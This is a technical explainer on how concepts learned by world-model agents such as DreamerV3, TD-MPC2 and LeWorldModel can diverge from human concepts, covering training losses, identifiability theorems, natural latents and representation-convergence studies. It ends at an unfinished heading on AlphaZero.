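# How the concepts learned by world-model agents can differ from human concepts, and how to check them

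## World-model agents and what it takes for one to have a human concept

A world model is a learned predictor of how an environment changes under an agent's actions. A world-model agent uses such a predictor to choose its actions or to learn how to choose them. *世界模型* (2026), an overview in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the brain holds a small-scale model of reality and runs it forward before acting. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) dates the modern engineering pattern to 2018, when David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built an agent in which one network compressed each image into a short code, a second predicted the next code, and a small controller used the codes to choose actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that people now also use the term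 for video generators, learned simulators and other systems.

The designers of a world-model agent describe what they want using distinctions such as whether a cup is full or a door is shut. These distinctions are human concepts. The agent uses an internal code that training has shaped for prediction, and training doesn't guarantee that this code draws the same distinctions. A distinction that the code does draw, and that the agent's predictions or choices depend on, is a learned concept. Problems start when the learned concepts differ from the designers' concepts, and understanding where they can differ requires knowing the parts of the agent.

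### From a camera image to an action

A kitchen robot filling a cup from a tap might use an encoder to turn each camera image into a latent state, a vector of numbers written z that summarises the situation. One recent encoder compresses a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 150,000 numbers, into 192 numbers. Nobody labels these 192 numbers, so none is marked "water level".

The latent dynamics, a second network, takes z and a candidate action, such as "close the tap", and predicts the next latent state. Feeding each prediction back in with the next action in a chosen sequence produces a series of predicted latent states, called a rollout. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) usefully keeps the word "trajectory" for what happens in the real environment. The robot can roll out closing the tap now, in two seconds or in ten, without risking a real spill.

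Something then has to rank the imagined futures. Many agents use a reward estimate R for each step and a value estimate Q for all the reward still to come after the rollout ends. For a rollout of three steps the score is

R(z₀, a₀) + γR(z₁, a₁) + γ²R(z₂, a₂) + γ³Q(z₃, a₃)

where γ, a number slightly below one, makes later reward count for less. The robot carries out the first action of the best-scoring sequence, looks again and plans afresh. Engineers call this model predictive control. The alternative is to do the imagining during training: a policy, meaning a rule from situations to actions, practises on rollouts and afterwards acts without any lookahead.

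According to Oh, the main attraction of this arrangement is that the dynamics are separate from the task. Designers can swap in a new goal and keep the predictor, along with whatever distinctions it happens to draw.

### Three families, by what they learn to predict

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, which uses a decoder to reconstruct each observation from the latent state. Other small networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues. Two further terms in the training loss pull the predicted latent state and the encoded one towards each other. Reconstruction favours latent states that keep whatever is visible, so they tend to encode both the waterline in the cup and the wallpaper behind it. The actor learns from imagined rollouts, which a critic network scores, and then picks each action directly. With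 one fixed configuration, DreamerV3 handled more than 150 tasks, and it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations.

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) dropped the decoder in *TD-MPC2*, arguing that predicting raw observations far ahead is hard and does not necessarily lead to good control. Their loss adds the gap between the predicted next latent state and the encoder's output for the next observation to the errors in predicted reward and value. This loss does not encourage the encoder to keep information about the wallpaper, or about the water level unless it helps to predict the reward, the value or the rest of the latent state. At each step the agent samples many action sequences, scores their rollouts as above, shifts its sampling towards the better ones and executes the first action. One such agent, with 317 million parameters, learned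 80 tasks across several kinds of simulated body.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained *LeWorldModel* without reward, using recorded images and actions, to predict its own next latent state. With that target alone, the encoder could reduce the prediction error to zero by giving every image the same useless code, so a second term pushes the codes towards a bell-shaped spread in every direction. The goal is given only after training, as a photograph. The encoder turns the photograph into a vector g, and the planner searches for the actions whose rollout ends in a latent state ẑ with the smallest squared distance ‖ẑ − g‖². LeWorldModel therefore learns its code before it is given a task, whereas the task helps to shape the code in DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2.

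In October 2026, AMI Labs released a layered model related to LeWorldModel that raised planning success in a simulated maze from 18% to 73%. Its founder, Yann LeCun, had raised a reported billion dollars for the company (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Google DeepMind's Genie 4 and Nvidia's robot model GR00T 2 came out within two weeks of each other, 科技日报 reported. Dreamer has learned online on a real robot. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control but still lists robustness, reliable deployment and transfer between tasks as open problems.

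### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

Many agents have no separate world model and map observations directly to actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if such an agent is sufficiently general, it has still learned a model that predicts its environment, whatever its architecture or training. Questions about learned predictions therefore apply to it too.

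The theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal along with the history so far and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "eventually reach state s" or "be in state s′ at the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. The agent counts as competent if, on every goal of this kind, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. Then anyone who can query the policy can compute an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

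|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two goals. Let P be the chance that a nudge tips the cup over. One goal is to beep and then see the cup tip at most k times in n nudges. The other is to flash a light and then see it tip more than k times. A competent robot starts with the signal for the more likely outcome. As k increases, the robot switches from the light to the beep near k = nP, so dividing the value of k at the switch by n gives an estimate of P.

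With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate of a 50% probability can be off by up to about 7.5 percentage points. For an event with a probability of 1%, the estimate can be off by up to about 1.5 points, which is more than the probability itself. As Richens and colleagues note, a competent agent may therefore have no usable prediction of rare events. They also proved that an agent which optimises only for the next step need not contain a model.

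The assumptions are strict. The world has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, the agent sees the whole state, its policy is deterministic, n is greater than one, and every state is reachable from every other. A world where a cup can break permanently violates the last assumption. In a small experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely on some goals, so the competence requirement may be looser in practice. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed the assumptions of full observation and a deterministic policy, provided δ is below one half. But his goals still refer to the true states of the world, and he points out that an agent can then achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals refer only to observations, an agent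 can be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying world.

This result helps less with human concepts than the paper's title suggests. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they show a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan, and that they recover the true dynamics rather than the agent's own picture of them. The theorist also lists the states beforehand and uses that list to phrase both the goals and the recovered probabilities. Such a list is an ontology, the set of things and states someone uses to describe the world. The recovered model is expressed in the human ontology because the theorist supplied it, and the agent may internally group situations in ways no person would. Finally, the competence assumption takes for granted that the agent pursues every goal as stated, which is what the designers of the kitchen robot would like to know.

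### Four conditions for having the concept

The concept "the cup is full" must meet four conditions to support the behaviour the designers intend. It must be recoverable from the agent's latent state, the agent must use it in prediction and choice, both of these must hold in new situations, and the agent's goal must refer to it. The second condition depends on the first, since an agent cannot use a concept that its latent state lacks, but a failure in any of the four can make an otherwise sound agent go wrong.

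Recoverable means that two situations with the same latent state never differ in whether the cup is full. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) require the entire physical state to be recoverable, which is more than a single concept needs. Recoverability is usually tested with a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from a frozen latent state. They trained their probe on 80% of the recorded episodes, tested it on the rest, and compared its error with that of a control whose correct answers they had shuffled. On CartPole, a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole, they cut the input to the world models TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel from three video frames to one. The probe's error on velocity rose from 10 or 11% of the control's error to about 130%, because a still image does not show motion. A robot that saw only one frame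 at a time could not tell rising water from still water, and no improvement to its planner or its goal would help.

The learned code can also omit information that is in the image. When the code ignores a difference between situations, this is called an invariance. When Maes and colleagues abruptly changed an object's colour in the middle of a sequence, LeWorldModel's prediction error did not rise significantly, but it spiked sharply when they instantly moved the object to a random place. This suggests that the code contains little information about colour, which is reasonable for pushing blocks but would be a problem if someone asked for the red cup.

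A concept can be recoverable from an agent's latent state without affecting its decisions. Suppose the robot's latent state encodes the waterline because a decoder needs it to redraw the image, but its policy depends on how long the tap has been running. With one cup and one tap, the water level and the running time always agree. A probe for fullness scores perfectly, even though the level plays no part in the decision. Testing for this requires changing the part of the latent state that carries the level and checking whether predictions and actions change to match. *Recovered or Memorized?* (2026) reports a test of this general kind on TD-MPC2 and a simulated pendulum. The agent's predictions stayed consistent with the simulator under some constraints, most reliably ten steps ahead, but the interventions did not establish that its latent state faithfully recovers the laws governing the swing.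 Nor does the result show that the agent failed to learn those laws, since the measure may have scored the model too low if it had learned them in a nonlinear form, and the test covered only one agent on one toy system. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider constructed a clearer case by giving a CartPole planner a perfect encoding of the state and adding noise only to the predicted transitions. The state remained perfectly recoverable by probes while the reward fell. In trained agents, they also found the reverse, high reward alongside inaccurate latent predictions.

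The third condition concerns distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. Suppose the robot trained on clear glasses, and its code picks up the water level from the waterline visible through the side. It does well on every test of recovery and use with clear glasses. With an opaque mug, the code no longer registers the level, so the robot keeps pouring after the mug is full. With a narrow vase, the level may still be recoverable from the code, but use fails because the dynamics predict that water rises as slowly as it does in a wide glass. Maes and colleagues list LeWorldModel's reliance on recorded data with sufficient coverage among its limitations.

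Finally, the goal may be about something other than the water level, even if the code carries the level, the predictions use it, and both remain true for mugs and vases. In LeWorldModel, a designer might specify the goal with a photograph of a full cup to the left of the sink at noon. The planner minimises a distance between whole codes, so the position of the cup, the posture of the arm and perhaps the light all count as well as the water, in proportions that nobody chose. A half-empty cup with the arm in the right place can therefore score better than a full one with the arm elsewhere. In DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, the goal is represented by learned reward and value estimates, and correct rewards in training do not determine what those estimates track. Rewards for full cups can match both fullness and the sound of water reaching the rim on every training cup, so the estimates could track either.

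## How training decides which concepts a model forms

The loss, the number that training reduces, largely determines whether the kitchen robot's latent state includes the water level. A latent state has limited capacity, and training fills it with whatever information lowers the loss most, which may be details of the wallpaper instead of the water level.

### What each loss favours

Leaving its recurrent memory out of the notation, DreamerV3 minimises

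L = −ln p(x | z) − ln p(r | z) − ln p(c | z) + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

Here x is the image, r is the reward and c says whether the episode continues. The first three terms are large when the model gives a low probability to what happened. L_dyn and L_rep pull the predicted and encoded latent states together, L_dyn by adjusting the predictor and L_rep by adjusting the encoder. Because L_rep has a small weight, it pushes the encoder only slightly towards predictable codes. The image term adds up over thousands of pixel values, whereas the reward is a single number, so this loss favours whatever takes up much of the image. Hafner and colleagues blocked either the reward and value signals or the reconstruction signal from shaping the code, and found that performance across 14 tasks depended mainly on the reconstruction signal.

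TD-MPC2 has no image term. At each step of a rollout its loss is

L = ‖ẑ′ − z′‖² + CE(r̂, r) + CE(q̂, q)

where ẑ′ and z′ are the predicted and the encoded next latent state, and q is the target for the value estimate. CE, the cross-entropy, penalises giving the correct value a low probability. The last two terms favour whatever pays in the training task. They also work against collapse into a single useless code, because a constant code cannot predict a reward that varies.

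LeWorldModel, which trains without reward, needs a separate term for that job:

L = ‖ẑ′ − z′‖² + 0.1 SIGReg(Z)

SIGReg projects a batch of latent states onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction are from a bell curve. If every input has the same latent state, the values are far from a bell curve. Among encodings that are close to one, the loss is lower for those whose next latent state is easier to predict.

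### Room for one variable

A small example shows how uneven the competition can be. Suppose an observation consists of two independent numbers, b and d. The background variable b, say the brightness of the kitchen, has variance 9. The designers care about d, say the water level, which has variance 1. The reward equals d. The latent state holds one number, and the loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the squared reward error.

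If the latent state keeps b, the decoder can only predict the average of d. This adds 1 to the loss for reconstruction and λ for reward, for a total of 1 + λ. If the latent state keeps d instead, the reward error is zero, but the missing background adds 9 to the loss. Training therefore keeps d only if λ exceeds 8. With λ = 1, the loss is 2 for keeping b and 9 for keeping d, so training keeps the background even though d determines the whole reward.

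Mixing the two does not help. Let z be any weighted sum of b and d, and let p be the share of its variance that comes from b. The best linear decoder explains a fraction p of the variance of b and a fraction 1 − p of the variance of d, so

loss = 9(1 − p) + p + λp = 9(1 − p) + (1 + λ)p

This is a weighted average of 9 and 1 + λ, and it can never fall below the smaller of them. As λ rises, the best code does not shift gradually from brightness to water level. It switches at λ = 8, where all mixtures tie. (A nonlinear encoder could interleave the digits of both variables in one number, but a little noise would destroy one of them.)

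Latent self-prediction favors the variable whose successive values are most strongly correlated, rather than the one that varies most, because the anti-collapse term fixes the variance of z. If the correlation is ρ, the best linear prediction of the next code has an error of 1 − ρ². Suppose brightness b has ρ = 0.99 and the designers' variable d takes a fresh random value at every step. Keeping b then gives an error of about 0.02 and keeping d gives an error of 1, so training favors b. If instead the lamp flickered and d were a slowly rising water level, the model would keep d even without any reward.

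Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, observed the same all-or-nothing pattern in trained encoders. When an encoder had fewer than eight numbers to represent a synthetic world with eight variables, it recovered as many variables as it had room for and recovered the rest poorly.

### Predictable is not the same as important

Some things matter a great deal but are hard to predict, such as whether a child's hand is under the hot tap. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested this case using small encoders with no planner. Each image had a corner patch showing one bit, over a background that moved predictably. The bit took a random value at every step and the agent could not influence it, but the reward depended on matching it. The encoders had the same architecture and differed only in their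 loss.

A probe read the bit with 100% accuracy when the encoder was trained with a reconstruction loss, but with only 51% accuracy when it was trained with latent self-prediction, where guessing gives 50%. Adding reward prediction to self-prediction raised accuracy to 100%. Reconstruction also kept the irrelevant features that Pendharkar put in other versions of the test, while reward prediction did not. Enlarging the self-predictive encoder's representation from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised accuracy only from 51% to 56%, but labelling just 2% of the transitions with rewards was enough for 77%. Pendharkar designed these tiny worlds to produce the failure, so the results show that it happens and why, but not how often.

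The preference for predictable features can also lead a model to encode only what stays constant. Wallpaper does not change during an episode, so a code that describes only the wallpaper has no prediction error. SIGReg may not prevent this, because wallpaper that differs between episodes can supply the required spread. *H-JEPA* (2026) defines slow-feature collapse as a code that is constant within every episode. LeWorldModel is vulnerable to at least a partial version of this. In *MotionJEPA* (2026), it planned substantially worse when the scene had a wood-texture background, cropped differently for each episode. The decline was largest when it had to push a block or move a jointed arm. In *CF-JEPA* (2026), two visual distractors made LeWorldModel collapse on every task.

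A common remedy is inverse dynamics, which also trains the model to infer the action taken between two successive latent states. This makes the code keep whatever the actions change, but it doesn't help the code keep information about the child's hand, which the robot's actions do not move. In Pendharkar's test, with randomly chosen actions, the inverse-dynamics encoder scored 52% on the bit.

Reconstruction avoids that loss of information, but it makes the model encode everything else too. *Segment to Focus* (2026) examines models that infer a code for what happened between two video frames. With an ordinary reconstruction loss, the model accurately reproduced an irrelevant background video, which it could do only by putting information about that video in the code. The model stopped tracking the background once the experimenters masked it out of the loss, but this method requires someone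 to decide what counts as background.

### Why perfect prediction still leaves the code open

Suppose training goes as well as it can and the latent state loses nothing. It still need not contain the water level as a number that anyone could point to. Take a model with encoder E, dynamics f and decoder D, and choose any invertible function T. Then define a second model:

E*(x) = T(E(x)), f*(y, a) = T(f(T⁻¹(y), a)), D*(y) = D(T⁻¹(y))

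The second model undoes the re-coding before each step and reapplies it afterwards, so it predicts exactly the same images and rewards for every sequence of actions. If the first latent state is (w, t), for water level and tap opening, the second might be (w + t, w − t) or a much more complicated re-coding. Observations therefore cannot distinguish the two models. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrated this on CartPole by passing the true state through a nonlinear re-coding. A linear probe then recovered the state poorly, while a nonlinear probe recovered it perfectly.

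Identifiability is the question of when the data and the loss determine the underlying variables. It comes from nonlinear independent component analysis, a method for recovering independent source variables from observed mixtures. This recovery is generally impossible without further assumptions. Klindt and colleagues list several that earlier researchers have used: the sources' statistics change over time, successive values depend on each other, an additional observed variable shifts the sources, someone intervenes on the variables, or someone labels them.

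Their own theorem concerns LeJEPA, the training recipe behind LeWorldModel. It pulls the codes of successive observations together while forcing all codes into a bell-shaped distribution. The theorem assumes that the world's variables are independent, normally distributed, and drift according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh noise. Every optimal code is then h(z) = Qz, with Q a rotation or reflection. The reason is that a linear function of a variable has a correlation of ρ between successive moments, a purely quadratic one has ρ² and a cubic one ρ³. For ρ = 0.9 these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, so any bend in the code makes successive codes less alike and raises the loss. Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse: within the class of worlds they consider, the normal distribution is the only one with this guarantee.

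This is about the best case available, and the model may still learn the sum and difference of water level and tap opening instead of the two quantities themselves. A linear probe can undo this mixing, and distances between codes stay the same, so a planner that minimises them is unaffected, but no single entry of z is the water level. The guarantee also weakens quickly on realistic data. For a simulated two-joint arm, Klindt and colleagues recovered the joint angles with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.95 when they sampled the angles as the theorem requires. On recordings of goal-directed behaviour, the overall R² never exceeded 0.5. Those recordings broke several assumptions at once, so the result does not show which one mattered.

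*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies worlds in which the next state depends on the current state and the action, z′ = Az + Ba + noise, where z is the state and a is the action. It proves that a model recovers both the state and the dynamics up to a rotation under two conditions. The least predictable of the true variables must still be more predictable than any nonlinear feature, and the actions must vary even when the state is the same. If a robot always closes the tap at the same water level, its data don't show what happens when the tap stays open at that level. If σ² is the variance in the action that the state leaves undetermined, a model with an excess training error of only δ can have an error of δ/σ² on a broader range of actions, which is a hundred times larger when σ = 0.1. The paper's experiments with synthetic systems followed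 the predicted trend, and planning improved as the actions became more varied.

Assuming that the world's dynamics are sparse gives a stronger guarantee than recovering the true variables up to a rotation. *World Action Verifier* (2026) builds on a theorem by Lachapelle and colleagues for worlds in which each variable's next value depends on only a few other variables and actions, in a suitable pattern. The learned variables then match the true ones except for their order and an invertible rescaling of each. One entry of z would track the water level, though perhaps on a nonlinear scale.

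Like the theorem about general agents, all these theorems recover variables that the theorist chose, and people may not think in terms of those variables. For example, "safe to drink" might be a complicated function of a hundred of them. A perfectly identified code would then contain all the variables needed to compute the concept, but no single variable that corresponds to it.

### Five kinds of mismatch

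A model lacks a human concept when its latent state does not encode it. For example, LeWorldModel's latent code for a single image does not include velocity. In *Frozen in a Frame*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the released models on four benchmarks and found that linear probes recovered positions with an R² of about 0.95 but velocities no better than chance. A better encoder would not help, because a single image does not contain velocity information. Giving the linear probe three successive codes did not help either, though the codes could encode velocity in a nonlinear form that a linear probe would miss. Likewise, a goal photograph can show a full cup but not whether the water has stopped rising.

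A model merges concepts when its code treats situations alike that people keep apart. Zhang and colleagues started a simulated scene twice from the same position with opposite velocities. The true futures moved more than 230 pixels apart, but LeWorldModel's predicted futures separated by less than 1% of that distance. The test probably exaggerates the problem, because the model had trained on a version of the simulator in which objects stop almost at once, and the experimenters turned that braking off for the test. In this case the code merges the two situations because it is missing a variable, velocity. A code can also merge situations when it has the relevant variable, for instance if it tracks the water level in a cup only up to the rim and so gives a full cup and an overflowing one the same value.

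A model splits a concept when it gives several codes to what people see as one situation. In *CausalDreamer*, Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) rendered identical simulator states against two backgrounds. The encoder of a large pretrained world model gave the images different codes, although nothing relevant to the task had changed. Splitting can hurt an agent's performance at test time. In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) report that DINO-WM, a world model that uses a pretrained image encoder, becomes less reliable under new backgrounds. To address this, they train an additional encoder to give nearby codes to states with similar dynamics.

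The background test also shows entanglement, in which the information is present but spread across parts of the code that also carry other information. When Jha and colleagues divided the pretrained code into two halves, the background change was split almost evenly between them, with 44 to 46% of it in one half.

Finally, a learned concept may have no human counterpart. No clear example from a trained world-model agent exists. The closest is *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026), which studies V-JEPA 2, a video encoder that others have used for robot planning. Liu sorted the encoder's codes into eight symbols without assigning them meanings. Different human actions mostly shared the same symbols and differed in how often each appeared. Knowing the symbol revealed at most 0.12 bits about which of two kinds of action the video showed. The symbols therefore don't match the human categories,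 but that could be because a continuous code was forced into eight bins, and Liu did not test whether any prediction depends on them.

### CausalDreamer

Jha and colleagues tried to repair the entangled code after training. They started from a world model with 350 million parameters, left its encoder unchanged, and trained new networks to re-code its output v into four groups of numbers. The groups cover the combinations of controllable or not and relevant to reward or not. Only the controllable groups receive the action as an input, and a reward predictor reads only the reward-relevant ones. The loss has the same form as in the two-variable example:

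L = ‖Q(z) − v‖² + 0.1 CE(r̂, r)

where Q turns the four groups back into the original code. The small weight on reward does less damage here, because the four groups together are as large as v and nothing has to go. The reward term mainly influences where information ends up. Jha and colleagues then retrained the dynamics to predict the new code, and a planner chose actions by the rewards it predicted along rollouts.

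The sorting partly worked. In the background test, 79% of the change fell in the reward-irrelevant groups on one task and 74% on the other, whereas the same change was spread almost evenly over the original code. Sorting had a smaller effect on planning. The table shows average scores, scaled so that random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1.

| Tasks | Original model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|
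| Ten familiar tasks | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| Six altered versions of familiar tasks | 0.246 | 0.307 |
| Four new environments | 0.028 | −0.055 |

Training the original model further without the four groups gave a score of 0.167 on the familiar tasks, so extra training alone does not explain the gain there. The average for the altered tasks combines gains and losses. CausalDreamer did better on both tasks with a new background and on the one with a new object, where it scored 0.222 against 0.005, but worse on all three tasks with a new maze layout. A planner can safely ignore the background but not the maze walls, and separating out irrelevant features has no obvious benefit when a relevant feature changes. In the new environments, neither model was meaningfully better than random.

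Jha and colleagues ran no significance tests, and with 20 episodes per task some of these differences may be noise. Their loss does not penalise reward information in the supposedly irrelevant groups, and they did not check whether the controllable groups capture what the actions do. The group names therefore describe what the designers intended the groups to hold. "Relevant" also means relevant to the rewards in the training data, so a distinction that only a later task needs could be encoded in either the relevant or the irrelevant groups.

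## Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

People who grow up on different continents, with different experiences, form much the same concept of a cup. The structure of the world may push every capable learner towards the same concepts, an idea the alignment researcher John Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. If it does, an agent could acquire its designers' concepts without anyone building them in. Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that a system's effects on distant things can be predicted from far fewer numbers than a full description of the system would need, just as the temperature, volume and amount of a gas summarise the motion of its molecules. The second is that these short summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use. The third is that many kinds of learner will find the same summaries.

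A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth's proposal for a research project on these claims, distinguished a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. The weak version is that the world can be usefully summarized, and the strong version adds that there is only one good set of summaries. The commenter doubted the strong version because languages, cultures and academic fields divide up the world differently even though human brains are nearly identical. Replying to a different comment, Wentworth agreed that the abstractions people use depend partly on their needs, since a tribe on a tropical island may have no concept of snow. But he claimed that the possible abstractions are discrete, with none arbitrarily close to another, so two people who both have an intuitive notion of snow have the same one.

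### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, gave a mathematical condition for two learners to share a concept. Their theory concerns latent variables, quantities that a learner's model uses to explain what it observes. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the observable world. A latent variable Λ is natural over them if it meets two conditions:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)  (mediation)

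Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)  (redundancy)

Mediation means that the two parts are independent once Λ is known. Redundancy means that either part is enough to work out Λ.

If a coin of unknown bias is flipped 2,000 times, many heads in the first thousand flips suggest many heads in the second thousand. But someone who already knows the bias learns nothing more about the second half from the first, so the bias mediates between them. The bias is also approximately redundant, because each half gives nearly the same estimate of it, with a typical error of about 1.6 percentage points for a fair coin. The result of the 37th flip is not redundant, because it cannot be recovered from the second half. Whether the coin favours heads is redundant in most cases but does not mediate, because someone who knows only that the coin favours heads can still use the first half to estimate how strongly, and so better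 predict the second.

Wentworth and Lorell then consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ and agree on where one part ends and the other begins. Each agent has a latent variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural.

The proof starts from a fixed value of Bob's latent variable. Given that value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But these two are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. Each value of Bob's latent variable therefore determines the value of Alice's. For the converse, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, because both satisfy mediation. For Alice's to be computable from Bob's whichever he chooses, it must be computable from X₁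 alone and from X₂ alone.

The first half of the proof doesn't require Alice's variable to mediate, so a human concept only has to be redundant, as long as the agent's latent variable mediates. If mediation holds up to an error ε_med and redundancy up to ε_red, the agent's variable leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about the concept. Wentworth and Lorell calculated this bound for a coin whose possible biases are all equally likely beforehand, where the concept is which side comes up more often in a batch of 1,000 flips. Knowing a second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side that is, so knowing the exact bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits, down from one bit.

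For a world-model agent, X₁ can be the past and X₂ the future. Leaving actions aside, a latent state is a mediator if it keeps everything in past observations that bears on future ones. It must contain any concept that an observer could read from the past alone and also from the future alone, such as the water level in a cup left on the counter. It isn't guaranteed to contain whether a child's hand is under the tap, because the hand may have moved. Real latent states are also imperfect mediators. For example, LeWorldModel's code for a single image doesn't include velocity, so earlier images would still improve its predictions.

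Natural latents do not always exist. The heights of a parent and a child are correlated, but nothing computed from one always equals something computed from the other, so no exact natural latent explains the correlation. The theorem also assumes that the agents already make the same predictions, and it does not limit how complicated the function from one agent's variable to the other's may be. Unlike the identifiability theorems, it does not describe what training will find. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that training should favour natural latents, because any other mediator contains at least as much information, which gives a learner with limited capacity a reason to prefer the natural one.

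*Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of this research programme, separates the claim that learners converge on the same concepts from any particular mathematical account of those concepts. Learners might therefore share concepts that are not natural latents, and experiments are needed to find out how much their concepts overlap.

### Do trained networks agree with one another?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It reports that as vision models and language models get larger, they become more alike in which inputs they represent as similar. One way to measure this uses captioned pictures. For each picture and its caption, the experimenter finds the picture's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model's code and the caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language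 model's code, then counts how many picture-caption pairs appear in both lists.

Some of the reported convergence came from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that measures comparing the overall layout of two codes give even unrelated codes a positive score, which grows with the number of dimensions. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which tends to be higher by chance in deeper networks because they have more pairs. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions to estimate the scores expected by chance, then re-examined 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one standard layout measure, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. The networks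 were similar in which inputs they placed near each other, but not in how far apart they placed them. That difference could matter to a planner such as LeWorldModel's, which ranks futures by distance.

Measured agreement also depends on how many pictures are compared. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that when the number of samples grew from 1,024 to millions, vision and language models agreed less about each sample's few nearest neighbours, while agreement between models of the same kind remained stable. Agreement between vision and language models held up when the neighbourhood grew with the set, to 1% of the samples. This suggests that the models share broad groupings more than fine distinctions, such as the one between a full cup and a nearly full one.

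The most direct evidence on world models comes from *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), which trained versions of DINO-WM with different pretrained image encoders to predict the same environments. The models' codes showed signs of converging, within limits set by the architecture. For several pairs of good models, a simple mapping from one code to the other preserved planning performance.

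All of these comparisons are between machines, many of which learned from photographs that people took and text that people wrote, so their agreement may come from the shared data as well as from the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises the philosophical objection that correlations between codes cannot settle what the codes represent. For example, two models could agree perfectly on which cups are full because both track the sound of pouring instead of the water level.

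### Predicting orbits without Newton

A learner can also predict very well without the concepts that people consider fundamental. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999. The transformer was a sequence predictor and took no actions, so it was not an agent.

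Vafa and colleagues then trained it further on a related task, predicting the gravitational force on each planet. When they supplied 1% of the true forces for our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. Next they trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples. They got a different formula each time, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which depends on a mass, m₁, but not on distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

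Their more general test trains a model on many small invented tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the world. A model that has learned that state should give the same answer to two histories that lead to the same state, and usually different answers to histories that lead to different states. On the board game Othello, models that nearly always predicted legal moves did poorly on this test. They tended to treat different boards alike if the same next moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues trained such models to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction often had pieces of the wrong colour but exactly the right set of legal moves. The original training had rewarded legal moves, so the models had merged boards that a person would distinguish.

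The orbit result depended heavily on design choices. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, random at first, so the model had to learn which bins were adjacent, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training so that the model would learn to correct its own small errors. Prediction improved, but the model still did not represent forces precisely.

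The last change was to shorten the history the model could see. For positions a short time Δt apart,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²

where r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A model that sees only two positions can add and subtract them easily, so what it has to work out is the acceleration. With a history of two positions, a linear probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions the figure was about 0.9, but the probe now recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse at about 0.998. The model with the long history had learned Kepler's description of the orbit, and it predicted more accurately than the Newtonian one.

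Ellipses and forces are both human concepts, so the two learners found different human concepts in the same data. The theorem on natural latents does not distinguish between them. Because the strength of the sun's pull was fixed here, the ellipse and the planet's place and direction of travel on it determine the force, and the planet's position and velocity determine the ellipse. The two codes can hold the same information, but a designer who wanted to adapt the model to forces would find the force-based code much more convenient. Liu and colleagues relied on probes, so they did not show that their Newtonian model would pass the adaptation test. They also used simpler data, with a single planet in each orbit and one time interval.

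### What AlphaZero knew about chess

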